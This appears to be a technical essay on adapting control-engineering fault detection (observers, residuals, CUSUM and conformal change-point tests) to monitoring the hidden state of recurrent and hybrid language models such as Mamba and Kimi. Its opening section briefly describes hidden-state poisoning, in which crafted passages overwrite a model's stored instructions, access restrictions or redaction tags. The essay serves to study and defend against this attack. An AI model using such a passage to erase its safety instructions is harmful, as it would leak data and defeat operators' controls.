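# Fault Detection Methods for Monitoring the Hidden State of Recurrent Language Models

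## Dynamical systems, recurrent language models and what counts as a fault

Fault detection is the branch of control engineering concerned with noticing early when part of a running system, such as an aircraft's hydraulics or a chemical plant, has stopped working as designed. Engineers often cannot measure the quantity that matters most, so they run a mathematical model alongside the real system, compare the model's predictions with the measurements they do have, and treat a persistent mismatch as a warning.

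The structure of some language models now resembles that of the systems those engineers had in mind. A recurrent language model keeps everything it retains of the text so far in a fixed-size set of numbers, its hidden state, and updates those numbers each time it reads another word or piece of a word. If the state goes wrong, the text that follows can go wrong too, so it is natural to try the engineers' tools on it. How well they work depends on what counts as a fault in such a model, which is less obvious than for a pump.

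### State, input and output

A system's state is the set of numbers that sums up its past. Anyone who knows the state now, and the inputs from now on, needs no further history to predict what the system will do. For a linear system that moves in discrete steps, two equations are enough:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the input, and y(t) is the output, which is what the instruments measure. The matrix A determines how the state carries over from one step to the next, B determines how the input affects the state, and C determines how the state affects the measurements.

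A closed water tank has one pipe running in and one running out, each with a flow meter. The state is the volume of water in litres, the input is the inflow per minute and the output is the outflow per minute. If 5% of the water leaves each minute, then A = 0.95, B = 1 and C = 0.05. (In a real tank the outflow grows roughly with the square root of the depth, but a straight proportion keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the outflow meter reads 2 litres a minute, the tank must hold 2/0.05 = 40 litres, so the volume can be calculated without measuring it directly. Control engineers call this property observability, and many systems lack it. If 2 litres a minute also flow in, the tank stays at 40 litres, since 0.95 × 40 + 2 = 40.

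The equations with these three numbers are the tank's nominal model, which describes how the tank behaves when nothing is wrong. A fault is a departure from that behaviour. If the tank springs a leak that takes another 3% of the water each minute, A changes from 0.95 to 0.92 and the volume sinks from 40 litres towards 25. The outflow reading falls gradually, to 1.94 after one minute, 1.88 after two and 1.58 after ten, while the nominal model still predicts 2.00. The gap between the measured value and the predicted one is the residual. A sensor can also be faulty. An outflow meter that reads 20% low shows 1.60 while the tank still holds 40 litres, which is close to the reading after ten minutes of the leak, so the size of a residual does not by itself identify the cause.

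Some residuals come from disturbances or drift rather than faults. A disturbance is an input that the designers expected but nobody measures, such as rain falling into the tank if it had an open top. Drift is a gradual or lasting shift away from the conditions under which the monitoring was calibrated. Cold water drains slightly more slowly than warm water, so a model fitted in July predicts less well in January, even though nothing has broken.

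A monitor consists of a score, a threshold and a response. For the tank, the score might be the size of the residual, the threshold 0.1 litres a minute, and the response closing the inlet valve and making a phone call. With those settings, the monitor raises the alarm in the second minute of the leak. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would trigger the alarm a minute sooner but cause more false alarms when the meter reading fluctuates.

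### How a recurrent language model updates its state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After each token, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding program picks one, appends it to the text and feeds it back in as the next input. In a recurrent model, text before the current token can influence these probabilities only through the hidden state.

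The best-known modern design is the selective state-space model, which arrived with a network called Mamba in 2023. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, trace its structure to recurrent neural networks and to control theory, and the family resemblance is plain in the equations they give for one layer:

h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

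y(t) = C(t)h(t)

A(t) = exp(D(t)A)

B(t) = (D(t)A)⁻¹(A(t) − I)D(t)B

D(t) = softplus(Linear(x(t)))

The state is now written h, and x is now the input, a vector that represents the current token. The new quantity D(t) is the step size. To compute it, a learned linear map turns the token's vector into a number, and softplus, the function log(1 + eᶻ), makes that number positive. A was a constant in the tank example, but here the current token determines how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new input is added.

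In Mamba, the step size D(t) sets both how much of its old value each entry of the state keeps and how much of the new input it takes in. A is diagonal, so each entry evolves separately, and its values are negative, so exp(D(t)A), the factor that multiplies the old value, always lies between 0 and 1. For example, take an entry for which A is −1 and B is 1. If the linear map returns −4.6, softplus gives a step size of 0.01. The old value is then multiplied by exp(−0.01) = 0.99, and the formula for B(t) gives the new input a weight of 0.01. If the map returns 0.84 instead, the step size is 1.2, the old value is multiplied by 0.30 and the new input gets a weight of 0.70.

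Mamba-2 (2024) uses the same recurrence but simplifies it to a single decay factor for each head, which is a group of channels that the layer processes together. Everything in a head therefore decays at the same rate.

### Forgetting in numbers

Even a factor of 0.99 per token leaves only 37% of a stored value after 100 tokens, and about four parts in 100,000 after 1,000 tokens. A factor of 0.3 leaves about six millionths after ten tokens. Some of the newest models accept a million tokens of text, and the factor would have to average about 0.9999993 to keep half of a value over that length.

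The factors vary from token to token, so the fraction of a value that survives is their product. A hundred tokens at 0.99 followed by one at 0.3 leave 11%. In Mamba, each factor is an exponential, so the product is exp(A × S), where S is the sum of the step sizes since the layer wrote the value. One token with a step size of 1.2 therefore erases more of the value than a hundred tokens with a step size of 0.01, which add up to 1.

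For a fixed matrix, engineers find the slowest rate of forgetting from the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is 0.95 for the tank. Eigenvalues are harder to find when the matrix is not diagonal, as in Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer from the Chinese company Moonshot. The layer first shrinks each channel of its memory by a separate factor between 0 and 1, then erases part of whatever the memory holds under the current token's key, a vector that works like an address. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that the combined transition matrix has only real eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1 if the erasing strength also lies between 0 and 1. The proof rescales the coordinates to make the matrix symmetric, then bounds it between two diagonal matrices whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. With the token held fixed, every stored pattern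 therefore decays exponentially without oscillating.

Old content shrinks at every token, whatever the sequence of tokens, because the erasing step never lengthens a vector and the shrinking step always shortens it. The eigenvalues of single steps would not be enough to show this, because they do not in general determine how a long product of different matrices behaves.

### Fixed memory, growing records and hybrids

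Most well-known language models are transformers, whose attention layers store a key and a value, both vectors, for every token so far and compare the current token with all of those keys. Later tokens don't overwrite these vectors, but the stored record grows with the text. Suppose a recurrent layer has 5,000 channels of 16 numbers each. It holds 80,000 numbers regardless of the text's length. An attention layer that stores 5,000 numbers per token holds 50,000 after ten tokens and five billion after a million.

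Because the recurrent layer's state has a constant size, the layer takes less compute to run on long texts, and a monitor can track an object of fixed size. But the layer cannot access earlier tokens directly, so it cannot recover information that has faded from the state.

Hybrid models interleave recurrent and attention layers. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that attention may restore information that the recurrent layers have overwritten, but the protection is partial, since some of their attacks on memory also defeated a hybrid. Because a hybrid can answer correctly with a damaged recurrent state, a good answer is weak evidence that the state is sound. For the same reason, an alarm about the state is weak evidence that the answer will be bad.

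### Where recurrent layers are in use

Several of the strongest models with downloadable weights are now hybrids. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the network's learned numbers, or weights) and a context window of a million tokens. Its architecture diagram shows three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every attention layer. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025.

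K3.1 Pro followed in October. Kimi describes it as K3 with further training, so it has the same layers. Kimi reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can run the model themselves and read its hidden state.

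Alibaba's Qwen line has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 the Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Constantin's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) reported that it used the design of the upcoming Qwen4 generation. PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the technical report, describes a mix of sparse attention and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that shrinks and erases its memory much as Kimi's does. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says the model has the latest Qwen architecture, which suggests the same mix of layers. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Alibaba has kept the weights of that much larger model closed, so outsiders cannot inspect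 its layers or state.

NVIDIA used Mamba-2 blocks in Nemotron-3-Nano, one of the models that Le Mercier and colleagues examined. It tags the model page for the later Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with "nemotron_h", the label for its hybrid Mamba architecture. That tag is evidence only about Lightning, and does not show whether the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which NVIDIA (2026) released in October with 120 billion parameters, has the same design.

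Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*, calls the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Bolt a "hybrid mixture-of-experts model". The term "mixture-of-experts" means only that each token activates a fraction of the weights, which has no bearing on how the model stores information about earlier tokens. NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 4, with a new architecture, in early 2027.

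Seven eighths of the blocks in AI21's Jamba are Mamba blocks, a larger recurrent share than in Kimi K3. The largest Jamba model has 398 billion parameters, but much of the direct evidence about hybrids under stress comes from the 52-billion-parameter Jamba-1.7-Mini.

### Four things an alarm might be for

Suppose a recurrent model has to summarise a 50,000-token contract, with an instruction at the top to leave out the client's name. An operator might want an alarm for any of four different problems.

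The computation itself can fail. A stray particle can flip a bit in the chip that holds the state, or a faulty routine can multiply two matrices incorrectly. Such errors vary widely in size. In the common 32-bit number format, one flipped bit can change 0.5 by less than a ten-millionth or turn it into a number with 39 digits. The operator can check for these errors by running the same tokens through the same weights on a second machine and comparing the states, which should agree up to rounding. This doubles the computation. The timing of the comparison matters because errors can fade. Mamba's update is linear in h, so as long as a layer's inputs stay the same, an error in its state shrinks by the same factors as a stored value does. A decay factor of 0.3 wipes out most small errors within a few tokens. But if the error has already changed a word of the summary, that word re-enters as input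 and can keep affecting the state after the original error has faded.

The hidden state can also lose information when every multiplication is correct. Thousands of tokens of contract language may have shrunk the instruction's contribution to almost nothing, or a passage with large step sizes may have overwritten it, either by accident or because an attacker wrote the passage to do so. Le Mercier and colleagues list possible consequences when such models act as agents, including forgotten access restrictions and lost redaction tags.

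Inputs can also drift away from those used to set up the monitor. For example, its designers may have set the threshold on English contracts, and then contracts start to arrive in Portuguese. The hidden state moves through regions the designers never saw, and the monitor's score rises. The summaries may still be good, in which case the monitor needs repair rather than the model.

Finally, the output can be false or unsafe even when the hidden state is intact. The state may retain both the contract and the instruction, but the model may still invent a clause or print the client's name because its weights make those words the most likely continuation.

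Only the failed computation departs from the designed dynamics. In the other cases the network computes exactly what its weights prescribe, so comparing it with a second machine gives a residual of zero, apart from rounding, however bad the summary is. The tank's equations described both how the tank behaves and how its owner wants it to behave, so a leak violated both. A language model's equations describe only how the model behaves. The leak also changed the tank's A, but Mamba's A(t) changes with every token by design, so a change in it doesn't indicate a fault.

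A monitor for lost memory, drift or falsehood therefore needs a nominal model other than the network's own equations. This model could describe what the state should retain, what ordinary inputs look like, or how the state moves while the language model writes true sentences. Someone has to write that description or learn it from examples, and it will be less exact than the equations. "Fault" can then mean only a departure from whichever description the monitor uses.

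One of these problems can cause another. A flipped bit can destroy the instruction to leave out the client's name, and the name can then appear in the summary. The problems still call for different responses. An operator would rerun a failed computation, re-enter a lost instruction, recalibrate a monitor after drift, and hold back a false or unsafe answer until someone has read it.

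## Tests for a change in a stream of measurements, 1954 to the present

The water tank's alarm compared each residual with a fixed limit, regardless of earlier residuals. Ten residuals in a row just under the limit are a much stronger sign of a leak than one, but they don't trigger the alarm. Factories were checking their production lines in much the same way when the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 to add up the evidence from successive measurements instead.

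The theory that grew out of this work concerns the change-point, the unknown moment when a stream of data starts to follow a different distribution. It applies to any stream of numbers, such as the diameters of machined parts or the residuals of a model. In their textbook *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, Basseville and Nikiforov (1993) use "abrupt" to mean sudden rather than large, and write that the main problem in most applications is to detect small changes.

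### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart set out the control chart in a book of 1931. An inspector measures a sample of N items, averages the measurements and raises the alarm if the average exceeds

μ₀ + κσ/√N

Here μ₀ is the normal mean, σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement, and κ is a number the inspector chooses, often 3. The inspector then tests the next sample without using the earlier ones. With N = 1, the inspector tests each reading separately.

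Two averages describe how well such a test works. The average run length is the mean number of readings between false alarms. The detection delay is the mean number of readings between a change and the alarm. A higher limit lengthens both, so it is fair to compare delays only between tests with the same average run length.

Suppose readings are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an alarm sounds when a single reading exceeds 3.07. Before the mean changes, about one reading in 940 exceeds this limit, so the average run length is 940. If the mean rises to 1, one reading in 52 exceeds it, and the alarm takes 52 readings on average. False alarms occur at irregular intervals, and there is an even chance of one within the first 650 readings.

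### Page's CUSUM

Page's test, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, gives each reading y(t) a score. The usual score is the log-likelihood ratio:

s(t) = ln[p₁(y(t)) / p₀(y(t))]

The density p₀ describes the readings before the change and p₁ describes them after it. A positive score means the reading is more likely under p₁. In the example, the formula reduces to s(t) = y(t) − 0.5. A reading of 0.5 scores zero because it lies halfway between the two means and is equally likely under p₀ and p₁. The scores average −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it.

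After the change, the average log-likelihood ratio per reading is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀, written D here. It measures how much evidence one reading supplies on average. For a normal distribution whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, so a shift half as large supplies a quarter of the evidence.

The CUSUM adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

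g(0) = 0

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + s(t))

The term g(t−1) is the evidence accumulated so far, s(t) adds the evidence from the latest reading, and the maximum resets the total to zero when the accumulated evidence favors normal operation. The alarm sounds when g(t) reaches a threshold h. In quality control, the number subtracted from each reading is called the reference value. It is usually set to half the shift that the user wants to detect, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook.

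In this short run, the reference value is 0.5, the threshold is 5, and the mean rises at the fifth reading.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Score | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

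The alarm sounds at step 10, although no reading came near 3.07. The step after the sum was last zero is an estimate of when the change happened. Here that is step 3, which is two steps too early.

Without the reset, the sum would fall by 0.5 per reading while nothing was wrong. After 1,000 normal readings it would be near −500, and after a real change it would take about 1,000 more readings just to return to zero. The reset also means that, while g(t) is above zero, it equals the largest total of any unbroken run of scores ending at the present. The test therefore in effect tries every possible change-point and keeps the one with the largest total.

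The CUSUM recursion can use any score that averages below zero before the change and above zero after it, including one a network has learned from examples. The proofs that the test is optimal apply only when the score is the log-likelihood ratio.

### How much faster it is

Basseville and Nikiforov give approximations, due to David Siegmund, for the CUSUM's run length and delay. For this example they come to

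run length ≈ 2(e^H − H − 1)

delay ≈ 2(H − 1 + e^(−H))

with H = h + 1.166. A threshold of 5 gives a run length of 938 and a delay of 10.3 readings, about a fifth of the 52 that the single-reading limit needs. The 1.166 allows for overshoot, since the sum usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. Leaving it out would change the delay only to 8.0, but the run length to 285, a third of the right figure. False alarms are much harder to predict than delays.

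The gain depends on the size of the shift. The statistics package JMP provides figures for charts that monitor both rises and falls. Monitoring both roughly halves the CUSUM's run length. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm.

| Shift in standard deviations | Single-reading limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
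| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The simpler chart detects large jumps faster. If the mean rises by four standard deviations, the first reading has an 82% chance of exceeding that chart's limit of 3.07. A CUSUM at zero signals on the first reading only if that reading is at least 5.5, which has a 7% chance of happening.

Shewhart's chart also does better if it averages several readings. With groups of eight and the same run length of about 940, the delay in the example is 12 to 14 readings, depending on where in a group the change falls. That is close to the CUSUM's delay, but eight suits a shift of this size, and a larger or smaller shift would call for a different group size.

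### Shiryaev's rule and the prior probability of a change

Page chose zero as the floor for the sum by intuition. Proving that any such choice is best requires a definition of "best", and statisticians proposed two.

Albert Shiryaev's answer of 1963 was Bayesian. Suppose that at each step a change that has not yet happened occurs with a fixed small probability ρ. After each reading, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the change has already occurred. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, state Shiryaev's solution: stop as soon as that probability exceeds a fixed level. The odds R(t), meaning the probability of a past change divided by the probability of none, follow a recursion nearly as simple as Page's:

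R(t) = [(R(t−1) + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] × e^s(t)

Adding ρ allows for a change at the current step, dividing by 1 − ρ removes the same share from the probability of no change, and the last factor is the likelihood ratio of the new reading. With ρ at 0.001 and a stopping level of 95%, the rule stops at the 18th reading if the odds start at zero and every reading is exactly 1. When the assumptions hold, at most one alarm in twenty is false, and an operator may find this limit easier to use than a run length.

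The difficulty is that the user must supply ρ. Basseville and Nikiforov plot the rule's results on simulated data for which the right value was 0.05. They judge the result acceptable with 0.001 and unacceptable with 0.9, so a rough guess may be enough. But even a rough guess can be hard to justify for a fault that has never occurred.

As ρ shrinks towards zero, R(t)/ρ approaches the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which needs no prior. To update it at each step, one adds 1 and then multiplies by the likelihood ratio of the new measurement. The statistic sums the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest.

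### Lorden's bound and Moustakides's proof

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, used no prior. Lorden looked for the test with the shortest worst-case mean delay among all tests whose average run length is at least γ. The worst case is taken over both the moment of the change and the readings before it. For the CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the earlier readings leave the sum at zero.

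The argument treats the CUSUM as a family of simpler tests, one starting at each reading. Each test adds up scores from its own starting point, has no floor, and stops if its total ever reaches h. When nothing has changed, any one of these tests has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ever stopping. Lorden proved that the whole family, stopping as soon as any member does, then has an average run length of at least e^h. After a change, the total climbs by D per reading on average and needs about h/D readings to reach the threshold. Putting h = ln γ gives

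delay ≈ ln γ / D

Lorden also proved that no test can beat this rate when γ is very large.

In the example, the formula gives a delay of ln(938)/0.5, or 13.7 readings, but the CUSUM's delay is 10.3. The two can differ at any particular run length because the formula is asymptotic, which means that the ratio of the true delay to the formula's value approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. A threshold of 5 guarantees a run length of e⁵, or 148, but the actual run length is 938. Using 938 in the formula amounts to assuming a threshold of ln(938), or 6.84, which would take longer to reach. By Siegmund's approximations, the true delay here stays about 3.4 readings below the formula's value however large γ becomes. That gap is a quarter of the formula's value at a run length of 938 and an eighth at a million, where the true delay is 24.2 readings and the formula gives 27.6.

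The CUSUM is attractive when false alarms must be very rare, because its delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between them. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/D to the delay, which is 4.6 readings in the example. Achieving the same reduction with the single-reading limit requires raising the limit from 3.07 to 3.70, which increases the delay from 52 readings to about 290.

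In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that Page's test is exactly optimal, even when γ is not large. Basseville and Nikiforov, who also credit a 1990 proof by Ya'acov Ritov, add that the result holds above some minimum run length, which is small in most practical cases. The proof assumes that the test uses the correct distributions before and after the change.

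### Changes of unknown size

Engineers can estimate the distribution before a change from normal operation, but few know in advance how large a fault will be. If the mean in the example rises by 0.5 instead of 1, the scores average zero, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random variation, and the delay is about 38 readings. A CUSUM designed for a rise of 0.5, with the same run length, would take about 31. If the mean rises by only 0.25, the scores still average less than zero, so the sum keeps falling back and the delay is about 140 readings.

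The generalized likelihood ratio test estimates the size of the change from the data. For every possible change-point, it finds the size that best explains the readings since then, computes the log-likelihood ratio for that size, and keeps the largest result. For readings with a normal mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best size is simply the average since the supposed change, and the statistic is

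G(t) = max over j of [y(j) + … + y(t)]² / [2(t − j + 1)]

Four readings that average 2 sum to 8 and give 8²/(2 × 4) = 8. Sixteen readings that average 1 also give 8, as do 64 readings that average 0.5. One threshold therefore works for both large and small shifts, though smaller shifts take more readings to detect. Because the sum is squared, the test detects falls as well as rises. When the alarm sounds, the test also estimates the size of the change and when it began.

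This flexibility requires a higher threshold for the same run length, because the test also picks the change size that makes ordinary noise look most suspicious. The statistic also has no simple recursion. At the 10,000th reading there are 10,000 possible change-points to check, so engineers often limit the search to a recent window. If they know the smallest change worth reporting, they can restrict the search to changes at least that large.

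Another method averages the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes of the change instead of using the size that maximizes it. The idea goes back to Abraham Wald. Moshe Pollak and David Siegmund applied it to change detection in 1975, and the newest tests rely on it.

### Correlated readings

All the run lengths so far depend on the assumption that readings are independent. So does Moustakides's proof, which *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* describes as covering readings that are independent and identically distributed before and after the change. Most physical measurements are correlated with earlier ones. Successive hidden states of a recurrent language model are too, because each update keeps part of the old state.

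If a faulty data logger records every reading twice, for example, each entry still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the CUSUM counts each reading double. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 then behaves like one with a threshold of 2.5 on the original readings, and its average run length drops from about 940 entries to about 140. The single-reading limit avoids this problem because it never adds entries together.

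The standard remedy for correlated readings is to replace p₀(y) and p₁(y) with the densities of the next reading given all earlier ones. The score then depends on how far the reading departs from a model's prediction, so the test in effect runs on prediction errors. Basseville and Nikiforov credit Rakesh Bansal and Titsa Papantoni-Kazakos with extending Lorden's results to dependent data in 1986. But the guarantee now depends on the model's accuracy. If the model misses some of the correlation, the errors remain correlated and false alarms become more frequent again. An engineer can instead keep the original test, replay recordings of normal operation, and raise the threshold until alarms are rare enough. The formula for the test's run length then no longer applies, and the threshold remains valid only while normal operation stays as it was in the recordings.

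### Tests that work without a known distribution

The need for known distributions was also a problem for users whose data were independent. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) proposes an alternative to the CUSUM and the Shiryaev-Roberts test, citing their very strong assumptions. The alternative builds on work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, who in 2003 began to test streams by ranking each new reading among those before it.

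If the hundredth reading is the largest so far, its rank as a fraction is between 0.99 and 1, and the exact value is picked at random from that range. These fractions are called conformal p-values. If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the readings follow. The test therefore works without knowing p₀.

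A change makes the p-values uneven, and the test checks for this with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it at each step by f(p), where f is positive and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. With f(p) = p + 0.5, a p-value of 0.99 multiplies the money by 1.49 and a p-value of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. While nothing has changed, the expected amount of money stays the same from one step to the next, which makes the process a martingale, known as a conformal test martingale. An alarm that goes off when the money reaches 20 units has at most a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of ever giving a false alarm, even over an endless stream.

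That is a stricter guarantee than any finite average run length, because a test with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. But detection takes longer when the change comes late, because the gambler slowly loses money during normal operation, just as a CUSUM without the reset sinks further below zero. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) works out a case in which the bet has exactly the shape of the changed distribution. Even then, the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, so a change after 10,000 normal readings takes at least about 900 more readings to detect.

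Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, again use a solution resembling Page's. They start a new bet of one unit at every reading and add up the money in all the bets. An e-detector is any non-negative statistic whose expected value, whenever one stops, is no larger than the expected number of readings so far. The sum is an e-detector because every bet is fair and one unit is added per reading. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches A, the expected number of readings before a false alarm is at least A. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first tests with a provable bound on the run length for many problems without a known family of distributions.

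A test can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a test that raises a false alarm at the first reading half the time, and otherwise runs for 20,000 readings, has an average run length of about 10,000. E-detectors rule this out. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) explains that an e-detector's chance of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m/A. With A = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first hundred readings is at most 1%.

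The older conformal tests had guarantees against false alarms but could be slow to detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the conformal version of the CUSUM can have a delay proportional to the square root of the run length. For a run length of a million, the square root is 1,000, while the logarithm is 13.8. One cause of the delay is a poor choice of bet. Another is splitting the money among several bets at the start. After a long normal period, most of the remaining money is in the bet that has lost least, which may be the wrong one for the change that comes.

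Their new test restarts the whole mixture of bets at every reading. It also learns which ranks to bet on by dividing the stream into short blocks, making a histogram of the ranks in each block, and counting the common ranks as evidence of a change when they appear in the next block. The learning may use only earlier ranks, because using other information can produce false evidence of a change. For example, a score that marks a measurement as "never seen before" would give almost every new reading the top rank, even if nothing had changed.

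With these changes, the delay approaches ln γ/D, which is Lorden's formula. To first order, not knowing either distribution adds no delay. In the paper's simulations of a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting made detection up to about 350 times faster than it was with the older martingale at a 5% lifetime false-alarm probability. Those simulations used fixed bets and a fixed score, so only the theorem supports the learned version.

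The theorem's false-alarm guarantee requires exchangeable readings, and its result on delay requires independent readings with one distribution before the change and another after it. The change must also come late, because a stream that changed after five readings would look almost exactly like one that had followed the new distribution from the start. No test that controls its lifetime false-alarm probability over a broad class of distributions could reliably tell the two apart. The new test also requires more computation than the CUSUM, which updates a single number per reading. At the thousandth reading alone, the new test's algorithm updates about 500,000 products.

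A score must first reduce vector readings, such as hidden states, to a single number. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that this reduction can lower D but never raise it, and that D stays the same only when the score preserves the likelihood ratio. A score that halves D doubles the first-order delay.

Correlated data break the conformal guarantee, because a stream that drifts slowly up and down produces runs of high ranks even when nothing has changed. Some e-detectors tolerate dependence. For a reading x between 0 and 1 whose expected value, given everything seen so far, is θ, the gambler can multiply the money by 1 + λ(x − θ). If θ is 0.1 and λ is 2, a reading of 0.6 doubles the money and a reading of 0 cuts it by a fifth. The bet is fair however strongly the readings depend on one another, as long as the expected value stays at θ. Shin and colleagues use bounded readings of this kind as their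 running example. Saha and Ramdas avoid fixing θ in advance by betting against every candidate distribution for normal operation and sounding the alarm only when the evidence against each is strong enough. They also construct a test for a two-state Markov chain, in which each reading depends on the one before it. In each case, someone must still specify what stays constant during normal operation, either an expected value or a table of transition probabilities.

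## Observers and residuals for systems whose state is not measured, 1960 to 1986

A test for a change needs a signal whose normal behaviour can be described in advance. Raw measurements seldom qualify because they also change when the inputs do. For example, a tank's outflow drops when someone turns down the inlet, even if the tank isn't leaking. Between 1960 and 1986, control engineers worked out how to subtract the effects of known inputs and of the unmeasured state from the measurements. The remainder, called the residual, stays near zero until a fault occurs.

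### Which states the measurements reveal

The single tank had one number as its state, and one reading of the outflow meter was enough to find it. With several state variables and few sensors, one reading is not enough, but a series of readings may be. In 1960 Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, called a system completely observable if a finite run of outputs determines its state exactly, and gave a test for it. For a system with n state variables and one sensor, the modern form of the test lists the rows

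C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

The row CAⁱ describes how the present state affects the reading i steps ahead. If the n rows are linearly independent, n readings determine the state.

Suppose two tanks with closed inlets drain into a shared pipe with one meter. Tank 1 loses 5% of its water each minute and tank 2 loses 10%. Then C = (0.05, 0.10) and CA = (0.0475, 0.09). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the system passes the observability test. A first reading of 4 litres could mean 40 litres in tank 1 and 20 in tank 2, or 80 in tank 1 and none in tank 2. A minute later, the meter reads 3.7 in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

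If both tanks instead lose 5% a minute, C becomes (0.05, 0.05) and CA becomes (0.0475, 0.0475), which is 0.95 times C, so the system fails the test. If the tanks hold 80 litres between them, the meter reads 4, then 3.8, then 3.61, however the water is divided, so we can calculate the total from the readings but not how much is in each tank.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. With the unequal tanks, an error of 0.1 litres in the second reading changes the estimate for tank 1 from 40 litres to 80.

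### The observer

Kalman's paper also contains a better way to find the state than solving equations afresh from a few readings. A computer runs a copy of the system's model beside the real system and keeps correcting the copy with the measurements. Kalman's version reached the exact state in the fewest possible steps. David Luenberger developed the general method from 1964 onwards, and Luenberger (1971), in *An Introduction to Observers*, set out the theory in continuous time. In discrete time the observer is

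x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + K[y(t) − Cx̂(t)]

Here x̂ is the state estimate. The first two terms advance it in time according to the model. The bracketed term is the residual r(t), and the gain K sets how strongly the residual corrects the estimate.

To see whether the estimate converges, subtract this equation from the real system's, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). The input terms cancel, and since y = Cx, the error e = x − x̂ follows

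e(t+1) = (A − KC)e(t)

The error shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of A − KC is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The residual equals Ce(t), so it also shrinks to zero, whatever the inputs are. Luenberger explains that a designer can choose any eigenvalues for A − KC, with complex ones in conjugate pairs, if and only if the system is observable. For the two equal tanks, no gain can speed up the correction of an error in the estimated split between them. That error shrinks only as the tanks drain, by 5% a minute.

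When only one combination of the state variables matters, a much smaller observer may be enough. In one of Luenberger's examples, an observer with a single state variable tracks the sum of two unmeasured variables in a system with four state variables.

### What two faults do to a residual

Take a system with one state variable, which the sensor measures directly:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), y(t) = x(t)

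With a gain of 0.5, the error obeys e(t+1) = 0.4e(t), so an initial error of 10 falls to 4, 1.6 and 0.64.

Suppose the estimate is exact when the sensor develops a constant bias f. The first residual is f. The observer then moves its estimate halfway towards the false reading, which leaves a residual of 0.5f, and the next correction leaves 0.3f. If e is the estimation error and r is the residual, then r = e + f and e(t+1) = 0.4e(t) − 0.5f, so the error settles at −0.83f and the residual at 0.17f. The observer's estimate of the state is then wrong by five sixths of the bias, and only one sixth still appears in the residual.

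A constant fault d in the input instead makes the residual build up. The fault adds d to the state at every step, so e(t+1) = 0.4e(t) + d.

| Steps since the fault began | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, sensor bias f | f | 0.5f | 0.3f | 0.22f | 0.19f | 0.17f |
| Residual, input fault d | 0 | d | 1.4d | 1.56d | 1.62d | 1.67d |

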